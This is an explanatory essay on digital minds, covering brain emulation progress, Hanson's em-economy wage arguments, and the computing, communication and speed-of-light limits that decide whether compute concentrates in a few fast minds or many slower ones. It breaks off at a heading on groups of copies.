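# Digital minds at scale: how computing power could concentrate in a few large minds, and whether that order would last

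## What digital minds are, and why they would compete for computing power

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Nobody has shown that one exists yet, but economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written about digital minds for several decades, largely because they would differ from humans in economically important ways. A digital mind's owner, or the mind itself, could duplicate it in the time it takes to copy a file. It could think faster on more hardware, and it would not have to die of old age. It would also need computing power for every moment of thought. That computing power might not be spread evenly among digital minds and could instead become concentrated in a few very large ones. A small literature examines how that might happen, what it would mean for everybody else, and whether such an order could become permanent.

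### Terms

Digital minds come in two kinds. Engineers would make the first kind, an emulation, by scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of what they find. The economist Robin Hanson calls emulations "ems" in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book-length study of a society of such minds. Engineers would design or train the second kind rather than copy it from a single brain, and descendants of today's machine-learning systems would belong here. Most of the economic argument can leave open whether either kind would have experiences, since a program that works, earns and pays for hardware has the same effect on prices either way.

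A copy is a second running instance of a digital mind, started from the first's stored state. The two have the same memory, skills and character at the moment of copying, then drift apart. A digital mind's speed-up is the number of seconds of thought or experience it has per second of clock time, so an emulation with a speed-up of 10 does ten days' work in one. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) imagined hardware on which a mind would experience a year in one second, a speed-up of about 31 million. He also saw the drawback that distances would seem longer, because messages still travel no faster than light. At that speed-up, a message would take about twelve days of its sender's subjective time to travel 10,000 kilometres.

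Compute means the capacity of computers to carry out operations, together with the memory, communication and energy this requires. A process is one running computation that an owner, or a scheduler (the program that shares out a machine's processors), treats as a unit. A process may hold one mind, part of a large mind, or ten thousand copies of a small one, so a data centre with three processes may house one mind or thirty thousand.

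Two numbers measure concentration. The top share is the fraction of all compute that the largest 1% of holders have; under perfect equality it would be 1%. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use for market shares, is the sum of the squared shares of all holders. If four holders have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the compute, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. It would be 0.25, the lowest value possible for four holders, if each held a quarter, and 1 if one held everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the rough number of equal holders that would produce the same concentration, which here is 1.9, or about two.

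The index can change greatly while the top share barely changes. If ten of a thousand holders have 5% each and the other 990 split the rest equally, the top share is 50% and the index is about 0.025. If one holder has 50% and the other 999 split the rest equally, the top share is still about 50%, but the index is ten times higher, at 0.25, because one dominant holder has replaced ten rivals. Both measures also depend on who counts as a holder. If the three small holders in the earlier example were copies of one person who pooled their decisions, the index would be 0.58 instead of 0.52.

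Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society, such as who rules or what people value, is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. A concentration of compute would count as lock-in if rivals could practically never undo it, but not if they could undo it within a generation.

### How far brain emulation has come

No one has emulated a human brain or come near it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any method that works, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation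 would recall the memory or report that it had none. An employer might settle for a simulation that did the job, but simulations tend to fail on tasks unlike those in their data.

Building an emulation takes recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome) and a computer model that fits both. No experiment has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved. Wiring maps are further along, with complete ones for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The cost of mapping each neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The largest dense mouse map that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human map they list covers a similar volume, and proofreaders have fully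 checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a larger fly map, covering the wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by neuron count, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

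The boldest claim to have turned a brain map into a running brain comes from the startup Eon Systems, which connected a model of 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the company's video, in which the simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The brain model comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Philip Shiu and colleagues. (Shiu works at Eon and is also a co-author of the 2025 report.) The new part is the link between brain and body, which Eon had not released, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring and how much from the link. Eon plans to produce a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Mouse and human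 models are still demonstrations. Teams have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but with simplified neurons and without the wiring of any actual person.

People who work in the field expect emulating a human brain to take decades. Maximilian Schons, another co-author of the report, recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a 2023 estimate for mapping the mouse brain allowed up to 17 years and $7–21 billion for proofreading alone. He now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, and expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar timeline. These forecasts depend on cost reductions that nobody has yet achieved on a whole mammalian brain.

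Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a simplified mouse brain would take about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One top-end chip from 2025 can do the arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would require four to seven chips. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each needed only as much memory as a mouse neuron, which is probably too low, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the same chips. Memory and the links between chips would therefore become limits before processing speed does, and the first human emulations would be very expensive to run.

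### What experts expect

If emulation is decades away, a designed mind may well come first. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about this and related questions in February and March 2025. The respondents included digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey used a stricter definition than the one above, under which a digital mind had to be capable of subjective experience and of being benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human.

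The median respondent gave a 73% chance that somebody will ever create such a mind. The median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle (88%, compared with 70% for machine learning), but they gave machine learning a 50% chance of producing the first such mind and brain simulation only 15%.

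Respondents also expected fast growth. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, the median respondent thought that all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a billion after five years and a trillion after ten. One reason respondents gave is that training a system takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains the first digital mind already owns enough hardware to run a great many. Some also thought that enough effective compute might well exist by then to run a trillion human-sized minds, which would need 10^27 operations per second if each needs 10^15, a common guess for the brain.

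These numbers are too uncertain to rely on. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. The answers also differ by profession. The median probability that digital minds would be created by 2040 was 50% among AI research and policy experts but 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. A minority expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. Still, the survey shows that a group of informed people regards a large population of digital minds, soon after the first, as a serious possibility.

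### Why compute becomes the scarce good

Skilled labour is scarce today because it takes two decades to raise and train a person. Once a digital mind has been trained, copying its files produces a second with the same skills, so skill stops being scarce. The second mind still needs hardware, most of which it cannot share with the first. Copies of one program can read some of their stored data from the same memory, as AI systems do now, but each needs its own working memory, and a processor that is busy with one mind cannot run another at the same time. A mind's demand for computing power also has no natural limit, unlike a person's demand for food, because it can use more to run faster, think longer about a problem or make more copies. The supply grows only as fast as people build chip factories and power stations, so the price of hardware determines how many minds run and how fast.

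Moravec described an economy of this sort in 1992. He imagined that most of the inhabited universe had become a computer network, where artificial intelligences live beside human minds that have moved into software. All of them trade for a living, and the essentials they need are memory space and computing cycles. Some convert raw matter into more computing hardware, while others design better hardware and sell the designs for computing space. There are also agents who work on commission, banks that lend space and time, and artists. Those that produce too little value to pay for their upkeep "eventually shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures", while others succeed and grow. Moravec's closest parallel was the life of corporations.

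Former humans do badly there because they cost more to run. Moravec estimated that a human brain could be stored in under 10^15 bits, but he allowed a thousand times as much for the simulated body and surroundings that keep a human mind sane. A person who insisted on the full environment would have to rent a thousand times as much memory as a rival who did without it. Moravec thought this expense would push people to give up their simulated bodies first and then, piece by piece, their human ways of thinking.

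Moravec adds the idea that minds could grow, shrink and merge as firms do, so that an unprofitable mind's compute passes to somebody else. He assumes the market in which this would happen rather than deriving it, and he gives no prices. He also leaves open how large the successful minds would become, since he describes corporations fragmenting as well as consolidating.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that people will keep copying an emulated worker as long as each new copy earns more than it costs to rent its hardware. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the wage slightly. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage has fallen to the rental price, at which point an emulation earns just what it costs to run.

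In an invented example, a million people in some occupation each earn $60,000 a year, and the hardware to run one emulation at human speed costs $10,000 a year to supply. The first copy earns $50,000 a year more than its hardware costs, so more follow. If the wage halves whenever the number of workers quadruples and, for simplicity, emulations soon do all the work, the wage falls to $10,000 when 36 million of them are running. Total pay has then risen from $60 billion to $360 billion a year, all of it spent on hardware.

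So far nobody makes an exceptional profit, because hardware sells at cost. But suppose the factories can supply only enough hardware for four million emulations. At that number, the wage is $30,000. Each copy would rather pay up to that much than not run, so competition among copies bids the rent up to $30,000, and the workers still keep nothing. Hardware owners then collect $20,000 above cost on each machine, or $80 billion a year in total, until new factories bring the rent down.

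A third possibility is that only one company has the right to copy the one person who is good at this job. That company would stop making copies long before the wage fell to $10,000, because each new copy lowers what all the earlier ones earn. On the same figures, its profit is greatest at nine million copies and a wage of $20,000.

| Case | Emulations running | Yearly wage | Surplus over hardware cost | Who receives it |
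|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying, ample hardware | 36 million | $10,000 | none | nobody |
| Free copying, hardware for four million | 4 million | $30,000 | $80 billion | hardware owners |
| One holder of the right to copy | 9 million | $20,000 | $90 billion | that holder |

In every case, any surplus goes to whoever owns what others cannot easily make more of, which may be chips, energy, sites, or the legal right to run a particular mind. An emulation that owned its own machine would do well in the second case, but as an owner rather than a worker. This matters for concentration because when wages only cover upkeep, those who live by work cannot save, and only those who already own something can buy more compute.

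The argument depends on conditions that might not hold. Copies must be good substitutes for one another, enough originals must be willing to be copied many times at low pay or have no say in it, and there must be no law that sets a minimum wage for emulations or caps their number. Hanson thinks competition would bring about these conditions in most of an emulation economy, because copies of a few willing originals could fill any number of jobs, but this is a forecast about institutions as much as about prices.

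### The objection from demand

All of this assumes that there is work for as many minds as the hardware can run. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Derek Shiller (2026) doubts that there will be enough in the coming decades. He counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. He estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. First, he goes through possible uses, from virtual friends and therapists to robots and office workers, and guesses how many customers would adopt each. Second, he projects the growth of AI chips and assigns a small fraction of their capacity to digital minds, 0.01% in a moderate scenario.

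Together the two suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit, and that the number of digital minds will be limited first by how interested people are in them, how comfortable people are with them, and how much people feel they need them. For example, he expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, because people spend only so much time with their friends and a program has no obvious reason to keep running when its user is away.

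If Shiller is right, the owner of a very large stock of compute would have spare capacity for now, and small users would have little to fear from a large one that outbid them. But he and Hanson disagree less than they seem to. Shiller's estimates stop at 2050 and exclude futures in which AI transforms the economy. Hanson describes an economy after cheap human emulation, which on the forecasts above may not begin until after 2050. Shiller also assumes that people build digital minds to serve existing human needs, so the number of humans and their attention limit demand. In Hanson's economy, the emulations themselves buy hardware, energy, repairs and one another's services, so demand grows with their number.

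Shiller acknowledges that his ceiling need not hold for research, simulation and office work, which, unlike social uses, don't necessarily depend on how many humans there are. He allows that fields like mathematics and biochemistry could absorb almost any amount of compute. Digital workers and the inhabitants of simulations contribute little to his median forecast but most of his average, because they appear only in unlikely scenarios, but in enormous numbers. Caviola and Saad's respondents seem to put more weight on those scenarios. Their median answer was that only 10% of digital minds would have a social function ten years after the first digital mind, although about a third of them expected a majority to.

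Compute can also be scarce in the economist's sense without being a hard limit. Hanson's rule applies as long as renting compute has a positive price. Cheaper hardware would not keep wages up, because copying would continue until wages fell to a lower level.

Finally, the two authors are considering minds of very different sizes. Shiller's hardware estimate is based on Llama-2 7B, a small language model whose seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. A human emulation would need 90,000 to 180,000 times as much memory, according to the rough figures given earlier. A stock of chips that is ample for virtual friends might therefore hold very few emulated people.

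## One large, fast mind or many small ones

Hardware that can run a thousand emulations at human speed could instead run one emulation a thousand times faster, as long as cost rises in proportion to speed. Hanson's wage argument does not settle which an owner would choose, because its unit is a worker at human speed. If fast or large minds get more done with the same hardware, a data centre may hold only a handful of them. Computing power would then be concentrated in those few minds, even if no copies ever worked together.

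### The case for a few fast minds

In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a machine that clones people instantly. He argues that it would cause explosive economic growth, because more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and output pays for more people. One reader answered that the crowd of copies would never appear. A brain has a huge number of neurons, and each fires a few hundred times a second at most, so many processors could share the work of simulating one brain. Anyone with the hardware for 1,000 people could run one person at 1,000 times human speed. That person would need to understand a problem only once, without splitting it up or explaining anything to colleagues. The same reasoning favours one mind at a million times human speed over a thousand minds at 1,000 times, so the most efficient population might be one mind or a handful per data centre.

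Suppose a problem takes two years to understand and another 100 years of work to solve, and the work divides perfectly among people. A thousand people at human speed each spend two years learning and then finish the work in 0.1 years, for a total of 2.1 years and 2,100 person-years of hardware. One person at 1,000 times human speed lives through 102 years, finishes in about 37 days of clock time, and uses 102 person-years of hardware.

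Most of that advantage disappears if the thousand people are copies made after the learning. A critic of the argument proposed training one mind on fast hardware, then copying it onto many slow, efficient processors. The original would learn for about 18 hours, a thousand copies would work for 36.5 days, and the totals would match those of the single fast mind. Hanson builds much of his economy on this method. His employers train one emulation and copy it many times, and copies that work for one day and then end or retire do most of the work. The need for learning is therefore a reason to copy minds after training, but not a reason to have few of them. The fast mind keeps an advantage only where workers would have to communicate a lot, or where one step has to wait for another.

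The reader further argued that the few fast minds would enlarge themselves by adding working memory or neurons. Every human-sized mind carries the same inherited circuitry, and it would be wasteful to duplicate that circuitry billions of times if a few improved minds could do more with it. The reader granted that more minds are needed as knowledge grows, but cited the mathematician John von Neumann as evidence of how much one person can master.

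Hanson, by contrast, assumes that brains will remain poorly understood, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. In the chapter *Variations* of his book, he suggests that later tweaks may add little value. He also expects minds to grow inflexible with experience and become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries. Three subjective centuries pass in under four months at 1,000 times human speed, and in under three hours at a million times. If Hanson is right, the owner of a very fast mind would have to keep restarting it from younger saved copies. Nobody has evidence on whether this inflexibility can be overcome, though a few subjective centuries is a long time to work on it.

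### Serial steps

Critics of the argument also brought up Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a job gains from extra processors. If a share *p* of the job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, *n* processors speed it up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 99.9% of a job can run in parallel, a million processors make it 999 times faster than one processor would. The remaining 0.1% takes a thousandth of the original time however much hardware is added, so the job can never run more than 1,000 times faster. A thousand processors make it 500 times faster, and adding the other 999,000 only doubles that speed.

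The reader guessed that a million machines might run one emulation 500,000 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if no more than about a millionth of the work cannot be split among machines. The reader argued that a brain has no central step that every signal must pass through. Engineers could divide the simulated brain into small cubes and assign each to a machine that exchanges signals only with the machines simulating the six neighbouring cubes. Small pieces might even run disproportionately fast, because each machine's data would be closer to its processor.

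Amdahl's law applies to the mind's work as well as to the mind, and for the work it favours one fast mind over many slower ones. One processor can do in *n* hours whatever *n* processors do in one, but the reverse is often not true. If 90% of a project can be divided among people, 1,000 people at human speed finish it only 9.9 times as fast as one person would. On the same hardware, one person at 1,000 times human speed finishes it 1,000 times as fast, provided that all of the work is thinking.

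A lot of work doesn't meet that condition. If a tenth of a one-year project is spent waiting for cells to grow or parts to arrive, no mind can finish it in under 36.5 days, and a very fast mind will be idle for almost all of that time unless it pauses or does other work. Fast minds have the greatest advantage in long chains of reasoning that depend little on the physical world. Hanson therefore expects programmers and managers to be fast, and thinks a very fast individual or small team might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system.

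### What speed costs

Another objection was that running a processor faster takes more energy per operation. In the usual textbook approximation, a chip's power use is proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage, and faster switching needs a higher voltage. Doubling both the clock rate and the voltage therefore takes eight times the power to do twice the work. On this view, a thousandfold speed-up would cost far more than a thousand times as much, and only rare tasks would justify it. The critic compared such tasks to high-frequency trading, where firms pay for microwave towers across a continent to save a millisecond.

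The reader replied that the argument works even if every processor has the same fixed clock rate, because the speed comes from giving each processor fewer neurons to simulate. This is a good answer until each processor simulates only one neuron. After that, only faster circuits help, and the objection applies again.

The chapter *Scales* in Hanson's book estimates the "top cheap" speed of a brain emulation, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If an algorithm could compute in 10,000 such cycles whether a neuron fires, an emulation could run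 about a million times faster than a brain.

According to the chapter, that estimate depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough for the fastest circuits. An ordinary processor running at a billion cycles per second would take 10 microseconds to complete the same 10,000 cycles, a speed-up of 2,000. Extreme clock rates would therefore matter for a million-fold speed-up but not necessarily for a thousandfold one. Nobody knows whether 10,000 cycles is the right number, because nobody has established how much biological detail an emulation needs.

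Memory, however, makes slow minds relatively expensive. As Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the processing but roughly the same memory. Slowing down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson used prices at the time and estimates of the brain's capacity to calculate that this point lies at around one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from one hundred-trillionth to one millionth.

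If so, memory is a negligible expense at human speed and gives an owner no reason to prefer one fast mind to a thousand slow ones. But the mouse estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues implies the opposite, because memory rather than arithmetic determines the number of chips. The two differ at least partly because they consider different kinds of memory. Grace mentions the price of hard disks, which are cheap but far too slow to run a brain, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues count memory attached to the processor. On hardware like theirs, a thousand emulations at human speed would need a thousand expensive memories, while one emulation at 1,000 times human speed would need one. This saving is a better reason to run a few fast minds than the cost of learning is.

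### Communication between the parts

The strongest criticism was that processors would spend time waiting for one another. Neurons depend on signals from other neurons, so a processor simulating only a few neurons would soon finish and wait for input. The critic compared this to a large language model, which does not run 173 billion times faster on 173 billion processors. The reader thought the limit was far off, since a data centre has about 100,000 processors, far fewer than a brain has neurons. But specialised brain-like hardware already divides work much more finely. A machine with 768 chips, 128 cores per chip and 1,024 neuron circuits per core has about 100 million circuits, each acting as one neuron.

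The reader then partly conceded the point. If the first emulations run on hardware with a separate circuit for each neuron, adding circuits would produce more or bigger minds, but not faster ones. The reader was no longer sure that a few fast minds would prevail, but still thought that serial programs might have an advantage, because they can use cleverer shortcuts and because few neurons may be active at any moment.

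The concession was perhaps larger than necessary. One circuit per neuron is a limit on further gains from parallel hardware, but those circuits could already be running far faster than living neurons, as the figures in *Scales* suggest. Another participant defended the original conclusion by arguing that, by the time extra processors stopped making a mind faster, the fast minds would have learned to use them to make themselves bigger, possibly as several connected brains that acted as one. Whether those count as one mind or several is partly a matter of definition, as it is with groups of copies.

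A numerical example in the same discussion seemed to show that an emulation could run no faster than about three times human speed. Suppose running a brain in real time takes 10 units of computation and 1 unit of data traffic per second, and that each machine, or node, can handle 10 units of each. Two nodes provide enough computation for double speed. But each node needs all of the brain's data, and in half the time, so traffic rises from 1 unit to 4.

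That conclusion holds only if all the nodes can handle just 10 units of traffic between them, for example because they all read from one shared memory. With *n* nodes at *n* times human speed, total traffic is *n*², which reaches 10 at a speed-up of about 3.2. In the example, however, each node can handle 10 units. Traffic per node is *n*, so the limit is 10 nodes and a speed-up of 10.

The limit rises much further if the brain is cut into cubes, as the reader proposed, with one cube per node. Each node then needs only the signals that cross its cube's surface. With *n* cubes, each has a surface *n* to the power 2/3 times smaller than the whole brain's. Running everything *n* times faster multiplies the traffic by *n*, so traffic per node grows only as the cube root of *n*. For illustration, the table sets the traffic across the surface of one undivided brain at 1 unit at human speed.

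| Nodes, and speed-up | Traffic per node if each needs all the data | Total traffic if each needs all the data | Traffic per node with cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

If the brain is divided into cubes, the same 10 units per node allow a 1,000-fold speed-up. The example's author accepted that dividing the brain by location makes the problem much milder, but noted that traffic would still outgrow computation as the cubes shrank. Long nerve fibres could make the problem worse than the table suggests, because they crowd together in some parts of the brain and the other cubes have to wait for the busiest one.

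Delay is a tighter limit than traffic at higher speeds. A signal that crosses a brain of 1,000 cubes passes through about ten of them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond at best. Ten messages take 10 microseconds, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as 10 milliseconds, an acceptable delay for a human brain. With a million cubes and a speed-up of a million, a signal would cross a hundred cubes in 100 microseconds, which the emulation would experience as 100 seconds. Faster networks and direct links between distant cubes would help. On today's networks, though, the reader's case is plausible for a speed-up of 1,000 but not for a million, even if a single node could run a whole brain in real time, which no existing chip can.

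### How speed limits size

Better networks cannot remove the delay imposed by the speed of light. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, which discusses planet-sized computers, notes that delays in the human brain range from a few milliseconds to about 100. If a light signal has to cross a mind within 10 milliseconds of subjective time, the mind can be at most about 3,000 kilometres wide at human speed, 3 kilometres at 1,000 times that speed and 3 metres at a million times.

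A large data-centre campus fits within 3 kilometres, so a single mind could use all of it at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a tightly connected mind could not span two data centres on opposite sides of an ocean. At a million times human speed, a mind would have to fit into a small room. With 2025 chips, the memory for a human emulation would fill dozens of server racks, which would not fit in that room.

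A mind therefore can't keep getting both larger and faster. If engineers can pack only a fixed amount of computing into a cubic metre, a tenfold speed-up cuts the available space, and the computing in it, by a factor of 1,000. Each part of the mind also needs ten times as much computing, so the largest possible mind, measured in human brains, is 10,000 times smaller. An owner with several data centres would have to choose between one mind running across all of them at close to human speed and several separate, faster minds.

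The 10-millisecond limit is a choice, and a longer limit allows larger minds. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses 100 milliseconds, the timescale on which a human mind acts as a whole, and finds that a human-like mind at normal speed could extend up to 30,000 kilometres. He also compares systems by how many basic processing steps pass while a signal crosses them. The human brain and the internet both score about one to three. Microprocessors of the time scored a hundredth or less, because signals crossed the chip long before the next step.

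Sandberg thinks larger minds with much longer delays might still be possible. Human reflexes and perception rely on quick local processing, and slower, brain-wide processes operate only when necessary, yet people experience themselves as a single mind. A bigger mind could add more such layers. Its top layer would think slowly, but that would do little harm if the fast lower layers handled almost everything. This weakens the size limit. However, such a mind would begin to resemble an organisation with a slow head office and quick branches, and would lose some of the advantage one mind has over many.

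A large mind also gets less processing from each tonne of matter than a small one, because long links take up a growing share of its volume. Sandberg sketches a computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Only 1% of each processing node's links go to remote nodes, but those links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a layer 1,350 metres thick around an interior filled with connections. Doubling the radius of such a sphere would multiply the volume of its nodes by eight and that of its long links by sixteen.

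The same delays limit how many fast minds can talk to one another. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* calculates that every tenfold increase in speed reduces the largest community that can converse without long pauses by a factor of 100. Such a community could have up to 2.8 billion residents at 100,000 times human speed, 280,000 at 10 million times, and only 2,800 at 100 million times. The essay calls this a "physics-enforced oligarchy", but the calculation only limits how many fast minds can converse easily. It does not show that they would own more hardware than everybody else.

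### Why Hanson expects many minds

Hanson expects most emulations to run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, with small numbers running much faster or slower, even if cost rises only in proportion to speed up to a million times. One reason is that signals take time to travel. To meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay, emulations at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of one another. A signal covers that distance and returns in 0.1 milliseconds, which they experience as a tenth of a second. That range is wide enough to cover a whole city, but an emulation at a million times human speed could interact this way only with others in the same building, and would have to compete with them for space.

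Hanson expects emulations to cluster at common speeds, each about eight times the next one down, because minds that talk a lot need to run at the same speed. City centres would host faster emulations and those with closely connected tasks, although the very fastest might often be on the outskirts. In *Variations*, he adds that typical speeds may slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. He also expects the cost of parallel computing to fall faster than that of serial computing, which would also favour more minds over faster ones.

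Specialisation also favours many minds. A fast emulation can coordinate more tasks, but slower emulations that each do fewer tasks do them better. Hanson therefore predicts one fast manager with many subordinates rather than one fast mind that does everything. Speeds in his economy are very unequal, but the population is still enormous.

The disagreement with Karnofsky's reader is about how much of the economy's work suffers from being divided among many minds. One mind may well design a large piece of software better than a thousand would. A fast mind would have less of an advantage as a doctor to a thousand patients who need separate conversations at human speed, because it would spend most of the time waiting for them to finish speaking. An economy probably has plenty of both kinds of work, so fast minds could dominate design and management without displacing everybody else.

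### A simple model of the best size

A toy model can illustrate the arguments so far. Suppose a mind with compute *C* needs a fixed amount *F* just to exist, for things like inherited circuitry and memory. It uses the rest to work, and its output is (*C* − *F*)^*b*. The exponent *b* measures returns to size. At *b* = 1, doubling the working compute doubles output. When *b* is lower, output less than doubles, because of factors like serial steps, waiting and poor specialisation.

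An owner with a fixed stock of compute wants the most output per unit, which means maximising (*C* − *F*)^*b* / *C*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*C* = *F* / (1 − *b*).

The best size is therefore 2*F* when *b* is 0.5, and 100*F* when *b* is 0.99. When *b* is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a bigger mind always produces more per unit of compute, so the owner should give all the compute to one mind. The table applies this to an owner with 1,000*F* of compute, with compute measured in units of *F*.

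| Returns to size, *b* | Best size | Number of minds | Total output at best size | Total output from a single mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*F* | 500 | 500 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 10*F* | 100 | 722 | 501 |
| 0.99 | 100*F* | 10 | 946 | 932 |
| 1 | all of it | 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 1.1 | all of it | 1 | 1,993 | 1,993 |

For any *b* below 1, the best size for a mind doesn't depend on how much compute there is. If the owner's stock grows a thousandfold, the number of minds also grows a thousandfold, and each mind's share falls to a thousandth of what it was. Technical efficiency then leads to a large population, and any concentration has to come from ownership.

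Near *b* = 1, though, efficiency hardly matters. At 0.99, an owner who puts everything into one mind loses only about 1.5% of the output available from ten. Someone who preferred a single mind because it was easier to supervise, or because it was their own, could easily accept that loss. At 0.5, the same choice would sacrifice 94% of output, and competitors would soon overtake anyone who made it.

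The model leaves out a good deal. Returns to size are probably high up to some scale and lower after that. Copies can share part of *F*, which reduces the computing power small minds need, and the output of different minds may not simply add up. Still, the model narrows the disagreement to two quantities: the computing power a mind's fixed parts require and the returns to making it bigger or faster.

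### Evidence from language models

No one can measure *b* for emulations, but language models provide some evidence of how much more hardware it takes to run faster. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so tokens per second measures serial speed. An operator can use extra chips either to produce each token sooner or to serve more users at once.

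Erdil models this choice on Nvidia's H100 chips. Adding chips reduces the time each chip spends reading the model's parameters from memory, but increases the time they spend exchanging results. Beyond some number of chips, the extra communication outweighs the gain and the model slows down, so its speed has a maximum regardless of cost. In his simplest version, that maximum is 966 tokens per second on 11 chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 234 tokens per second on 26 chips for one with 70 billion.

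A model's shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger is about ten times slower even at its fastest. Measurements on Google's PaLM models fit this well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In existing systems, size therefore limits speed long before the speed of light becomes the main obstacle.

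Running near maximum speed is also very expensive. In Erdil's full model, an efficient configuration for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, uses 8 chips to serve 58 requests at once, at 61 tokens per second each. The fastest configuration reaches 122 tokens per second but uses 48 chips for a single request. Doubling the speed therefore takes about 350 times as much hardware per request and makes each token about 170 times as expensive. Fitting a single exponent to these two points, ignoring fixed costs, gives a *b* of about 0.12. This estimate is low because most of the extra hardware goes toward the last few tokens per second, and moderate speed-ups need far less.

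Communication between processors causes much of this. When Erdil leaves out limits on how much data the network can carry, the fastest configuration's cost per token is only about three times the minimum needed for the arithmetic. Critics of the few-minds argument who worried about traffic between processors were right, at least about today's hardware.

Erdil finds signs that users value speed highly, so value may rise faster than output per second. To match the speeds that providers offer, he has to assume that the value of a token rises with about the third power of speed, although one of his tables uses the fourth. With the third power, doubling the speed makes each token worth eight times as much, and the user gets twice as many of them, so value per second rises sixteenfold. With 350 times the hardware, that gives a *b* of about 0.47, still well below 1. But Erdil infers this preference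 from what providers sell, mostly to humans who dislike waiting, and digital minds working for one another might value speed differently.

Operators can also turn some serial work into parallel work. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those that fit its own predictions. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter model, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, for a slightly higher price per token. Better methods can therefore reduce the serial share in Amdahl's law. New hardware has done less for speed. Erdil estimates that each generation of Nvidia chips raises speed at a given cost per token by only about 25%, while halving the number of chips needed. This fits Hanson's expectation that the cost of parallel computing will fall faster than that of serial computing.

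These figures are a poor guide to emulations for two reasons. Serving 58 requests together is efficient because they all use the same parameters, which the chips read from memory once for the whole group. Emulations that learn from experience would each have their own changing connections and could share much less, so running many slow ones would lose part of its efficiency advantage. Erdil also measures how fast a model produces text, but not whether one long chain of reasoning solves more problems than many short ones using the same compute. A full estimate of *b* would need both measurements. The evidence so far suggests that returns to speed fall well below 1 at the highest speeds on present hardware, but it doesn't settle whether they are close to 1 at moderate speeds. If they are, an owner would give up little by running a few large minds at those speeds.

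## Groups of copies that act as one

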